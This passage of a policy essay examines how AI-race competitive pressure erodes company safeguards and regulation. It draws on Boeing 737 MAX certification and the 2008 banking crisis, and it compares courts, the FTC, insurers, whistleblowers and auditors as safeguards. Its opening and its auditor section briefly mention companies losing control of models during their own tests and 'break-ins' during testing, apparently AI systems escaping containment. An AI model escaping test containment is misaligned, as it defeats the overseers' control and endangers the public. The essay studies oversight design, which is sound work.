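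But alarm doesn't explain the kind of rules that followed, which are what one would expect from a government that still wants to win the race. The incidents showed companies losing control of models during their own tests, and if the incidents had outweighed the race, one would expect the government to act on that danger first. The administration instead controlled foreigners' access, tested for hacking ability, decided who could use a model early, and left the rest to a voluntary accord. A state in a race has good reason to guard a powerful technology from its enemies and to learn what its own companies have built, but much less reason to slow those companies down.

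Race pressure doesn't weaken all regulation, and it may strengthen controls on theft, foreign access and cyberattacks. The claim that it weakens company safeguards and regulation together holds up better for rules that would slow development or prevent accidents. Company promises to delay have become conditional there, and the federal government has mostly asked the companies to police themselves, so company safeguards and federal regulation are barely separate.

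Anthropic's delay shows that a company can resist competitive pressure for six weeks, and some legislators support the SAFE AI Act, which would require every company to do so. If Congress passed binding limits on the pace of development while Chinese models were still close behind, even the narrower claim would be hard to defend.

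## Which safeguards hold up under competitive pressure

Binding limits on AI development would help only as long as they were kept and enforced. A later Congress could repeal a law like the SAFE AI Act, and officials could stop enforcing it much sooner. Aviation and banking offer some guidance on which safeguards last, because companies in both industries competed fiercely under regulators who failed, and official inquiries then examined why.

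### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its popular A320 jet with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing planned to respond with a new plane around the end of the decade. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for more than ten years, warned it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August 2011, Boeing had decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. One analyst estimated this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

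The larger engines made the new 737 MAX less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of the main congressional inquiry, attributes much of Boeing's conduct to its rivalry with Airbus. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report. Boeing cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more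 certification work and pilot training.

It was much less clear from the inquiry that the rivalry influenced the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, but committee staff mostly blamed this on thin staffing, increasingly complex aircraft and regulatory capture. About 45 FAA employees oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who checked designs on the agency's behalf. Delegation was also much older than the A320neo. In *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*, the FAA's acting head told Congress that it went back to the 1920s.

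The FAA had no reason to want to beat Airbus, but competition still affected certification because the agency had delegated part of the work to Boeing, Airbus's competitor. Boeing paid and supervised the employees who represented the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Four of these representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation, with a result he called catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response time of four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

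Arguments about competitiveness reached Congress, but too late to affect the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017. A 2018 law required the FAA to streamline certification and make full use of delegation. Boeing and others had lobbied for it, according to AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019). According to an industry statement in SpaceNews, the law would help secure America's position as "a global aviation leader".

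After the crashes, Congress passed an act in December 2020 that overhauled delegation, banned undue pressure on the company employees who certify designs, and repealed the 2018 provisions (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing final safety certificates for new planes. It restored that authority for the 737 MAX and 787 in July 2026, after an eight-month review (Walsh 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

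Congress weakened even the 2020 act in one respect. The act had given Boeing two years to get its remaining MAX models certified without a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. In July 2022, with two models still waiting, Boeing's chief executive warned that the company might cancel the larger one, a competitor to Airbus' A321neo. That December, Congress exempted both models in return for other safety upgrades. The deadlines for those upgrades run from the FAA's certification of the larger model in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). Competition probably helped Boeing get its exemption, but Congress had to grant it by public vote.

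### Banks, New York and London

The 2008 financial crisis involved competition among banks, among regulators and, less clearly, among financial centers. The U.S. Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies, had loosened their standards partly to win back market share. It also criticized the government for letting firms choose their regulators, in what it called "a race to the weakest supervisor". Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, switched in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and so stood to lose income if strict supervision drove them away.

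The commission's majority put more weight on other causes, including excessive borrowing, poor management, faith in self-regulation and $2.7 billion of lobbying over a decade. Three of the four dissenting Republicans argued that housing bubbles had also appeared in countries with quite different rules. If they were right, American deregulation, whatever prompted it, can't have been the main cause.

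Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) examined its own supervision of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which the government had rescued in 2008. RBS had made only limited checks on the Dutch bank ABN AMRO before it and its partners outbid Barclays for it. The FSA mainly blamed RBS's decisions, weak international capital rules and flaws in its own approach. But it also described sustained political pressure to regulate with a "light touch" and keep London's competitive position in mind, and the law had required it to consider Britain's competitiveness.

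Officials in New York also worried about competition from London. In January 2007, a McKinsey report for Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Senator Chuck Schumer warned that the city was losing ground and recommended lighter regulation. By then, lenders had already made many of the worst mortgages, so the report can't explain much of the lax regulation in the United States. The evidence that rivalry between financial centers weakened regulation is stronger for London.

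Foreign rules also led to some American supervision. In 2004, after the EU decided that large investment banks operating there needed a supervisor for their whole corporate group, the US Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary program for five of them. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers had failed, two of the others had sold themselves to rivals, and the remaining two had become bank holding companies. The commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the program and said voluntary regulation "does not work". The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

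After the crisis, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, and international rules raised the minimum capital for banks. Britain split up the FSA in 2013 and dropped the regulator's duty to consider the country's competitive position. In 2023, Parliament partly restored this link between competition and regulation by giving the FSA's successors a secondary objective of promoting growth and international competitiveness.

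### Who can remove a safeguard, and how fast

The table ranks AI safeguards roughly from easiest to hardest for the US government or an AI company to remove. The order is a judgment based on American law and the cases covered so far.

| Safeguard | Who can remove it | Usual time | How it can weaken sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | A day | The company interprets its own thresholds generously |
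| Executive order | The president | A day | Agencies miss their deadlines |
| Agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Often a year or more | Officials stop enforcing it |
| Court judgment | A higher court, or legislators who change the law | Months to years | A court suspends it during an appeal |
| Federal statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Months to years | Exemptions, delays or a small budget |
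| Law of another state | That state, Congress or a federal court | Usually years | Lawsuits or threats to withhold federal money |
| Law of another country | That country's legislators | Beyond Washington's control | Trade threats, or companies withholding products |

Court judgments are hard to classify as durable or fragile safeguards because they last only as long as the law behind them. Congress can undo a ruling about a statute by amending the statute, but it can't undo a constitutional ruling that way.

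The weakening of a safeguard that stays on the books may matter more than outright repeal. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA kept its certification rules largely unchanged but delegated more of the certification work to Boeing. A law that creates an AI regulator could fail in the same way if the regulator has to rely on the companies' own tests.

A safeguard that is hard to remove is also hard to correct. Suppose a good rule is worth B a year to the public and a bad one costs C a year. Let p be the chance that the rule is bad, and r the chance that a government under race pressure would remove a good one. If the government would always remove a bad rule, making removal take a year longer is worthwhile when

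(1 − p)rB > pC

If B equals C and r is 50%, the extra year is worthwhile only if p is below one in three. If r is only 10%, p must be below one in 11. Strong race pressure is therefore a reason to lock in rules that lawmakers are fairly sure about, but not rules that are little better than guesses.

A duty to report serious incidents will probably still make sense in ten years, but a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations may not, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Legislators can put the duty in a statute and let an agency update the number, as the EU's AI Act does for its most demanding rules on general-purpose models. Expiry dates also remove outdated rules, but they let a government worried about a race drop a safeguard by doing nothing.

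### Courts and liability

A safeguard can be fairly unreliable and still be useful if the race doesn't affect it. In the earlier example, strong race pressure raised each layer's chance of failure from 10% to 50%, and both layers failed together 13% of the time. With a third layer of the same kind, all three would fail together 6.3% of the time. If the third layer instead failed 40% of the time regardless of the race, that figure would drop to 5.2%, even though this layer is less reliable on average than the others.

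Courts may hold up under competitive pressure because judges gain nothing if a particular company wins the race, though courts are slow and often act only after someone has been hurt. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and cite AI cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings about the technology (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

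An order against all five companies would address the collective action problem, because none would fall behind the others. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and a judge may well hesitate to halt much of an industry at the request of four nonprofits. The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies' conduct harmed them. They say they had to divert resources from other work, which California's courts have accepted as harm in some cases. A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests, might be easier to win.

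Florida took a more conventional approach in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its consumer protection law, alleging that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety, according to Fortune (2026). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs blamed the alleged harms on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". EPIC says the state also wants the court to find that ChatGPT's marketing and distribution are a public nuisance. These are allegations, but they show that the AI race, which companies cite in Washington as a reason for leniency, can be used against them in court.

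Race pressure could affect liability through the standard of care. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with similar companies, so if every developer has cut its testing, short tests may look normal. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after neither had a working radio to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise hold AI developers to a higher standard than their rivals' conduct, though it doesn't have to.

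Lawmakers could weaken liability more directly by exempting AI developers from it. The White House framework of March 2026 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits. Congress did something similar in 1957, when it capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident to encourage them to build reactors. An exemption for AI would also weaken insurance, because companies have little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring.

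### Consumer law and insurers

A 1938 law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

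Consumer law could make some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company advertises a safety test and doesn't run it, the FTC can argue that the company deceived its customers. This doesn't require a new statute, which opponents of AI regulation could block. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Pressure to win the AI race can weaken the FTC's enforcement of even a long-standing law. In 2025, Trump removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners and, in his AI Action Plan, directed it to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. Congress had not changed the law, but that December the FTC cited the plan when it set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. This pressure doesn't always prevail, though. The next year, under the same administration, the FTC began investigating two leading AI companies.

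Insurers lose money when their customers cause harm, which gives them a reason to ask about safety. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion in damage that has a 2% chance of happening each year. It must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If an outside audit would halve the risk, the insurer could offer a discount of up to $10 million a year, which might cover the cost of the audit.

That works well for risks with a long record of claims. Insurers have little experience with frontier AI, and no policy could cover a disaster big enough to bankrupt the insurer. Some are withdrawing. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Competition could also push the insurers that stay to lower their standards, because one that demands expensive tests may lose customers to one that doesn't,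 as happened with ships in Rasmussen's account.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees often know about a danger before any regulator does. In June 2018, less than five months before the first 737 MAX crash, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's factory, wrote to the head of the 737 program, who was responsible for keeping production going. Pierson said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. He later told Congress that when he said the military would halt production over such problems, the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production.

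California's SB 53 now gives some protection to AI employees who take such warnings outside the company. A Connecticut law signed in May 2026 also includes protections for people who report dangers from frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Employees can report problems that inspectors wouldn't know to look for, but federal law could preempt these state protections. The race also affects employees' financial incentives. Boeing gave the MAX's chief engineer restricted stock options after the plane's first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Many AI employees own shares that will be worth far more if their company wins. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could strip former staff of their vested equity if they criticized the company.

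Independent auditors don't depend on an employee being brave enough to report a problem, but they need access. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), the AI auditor Anna August describes a university chatbot that opened students' personal records unnecessarily. The engineers fixed the problem but kept no official record, and August learned of it only because the university had hired her.

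August proposes three legal requirements:

- Companies would register frontier models before deployment.
- They would report incidents within a fixed time.
- Independent audits would cover the places where companies test models, as well as finished products.

August points out that none of these safeguards requires a company to slow down, which should make them easier to keep during a race. She audits AI systems for a living, so she would benefit from more audits. But the summer's break-ins happened during testing, so audits of finished products would have missed them.

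Auditors can lose their independence much as Boeing's representatives did, especially if the companies they audit choose and pay them, as in Illinois. A public body could instead assign auditors, pay them from a levy on all developers and give them a legal right to see test records. Anthropic voluntarily let METR see confidential data and publish criticism, but it could refuse next time.

### Removing the shared cause or cutting the links

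When gas detectors in a humid room keep failing, an engineer can remove the shared cause by drying out the room. The engineer can also cut coupling factors, the similarities that expose the detectors to the same cause, by moving some detectors, using different designs, or having different people test them on different days. The earlier race example roughly shows how these two approaches compare for AI.

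| Change | Chance each layer fails | Chance both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% and 30% | 13% |
| Strong race pressure half as often | 20% and 20% | 7% |
| One layer fully shielded from the race | 10% and 30% | 3% |
| Race pressure always weak | 10% and 10% | 1% |

Fully shielding one layer from competitive pressure helps more than making strong pressure half as common, but full protection is probably unrealistic. If shielding only lowered one layer's chance of failing under strong pressure from 50% to 30%, both layers would still fail at the same time in 8% of cases.

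Removing the competitive pressure that weakens both safeguards and regulation would require limits that bind every serious competitor and that outsiders can verify. Inspectors can find large data centers and count the chips in them, but they would have a much harder time telling whether those chips are training a new model or serving customers, and an even harder time noticing that a company has found a more efficient training method. Evaluators inside the companies would help, but an American law couldn't place them in Chinese companies.

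Common rules can also create a shared weakness. The international capital standards for banks were partly meant to stop countries from competing through lax rules. But the version in place by 2008 let many large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, so a mistake in the standard could affect banks in many countries at once. An AI treaty that relied on companies' own capability tests would have the same problem.

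Cutting the links is less ambitious and doesn't require an agreement with China. The aviation and banking cases suggest where to start:

- Fund an AI regulator through a levy that every developer pays, so that no company can take its fees elsewhere.
- Keep people who certify a model off the developer's payroll.
- Give the job of promoting the industry to a different agency.
- Require companies to send incident reports directly to more than one authority, so that no single office can ignore them.

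Congress has separated promotion from safety before. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up because the two jobs conflicted, and gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by contrast, has both national security and competitiveness in its mission.

A regulator that doesn't rely on company staff can end up knowing less about what it regulates. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees partly because they understood the planes better than its own small staff did. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". A regulator that barred company staff from testing AI models but couldn't afford its own experts would miss most of the problems. Shielding a regulator from the race therefore means paying enough to hire people whom the AI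 companies also want, which gets more expensive as the race intensifies.
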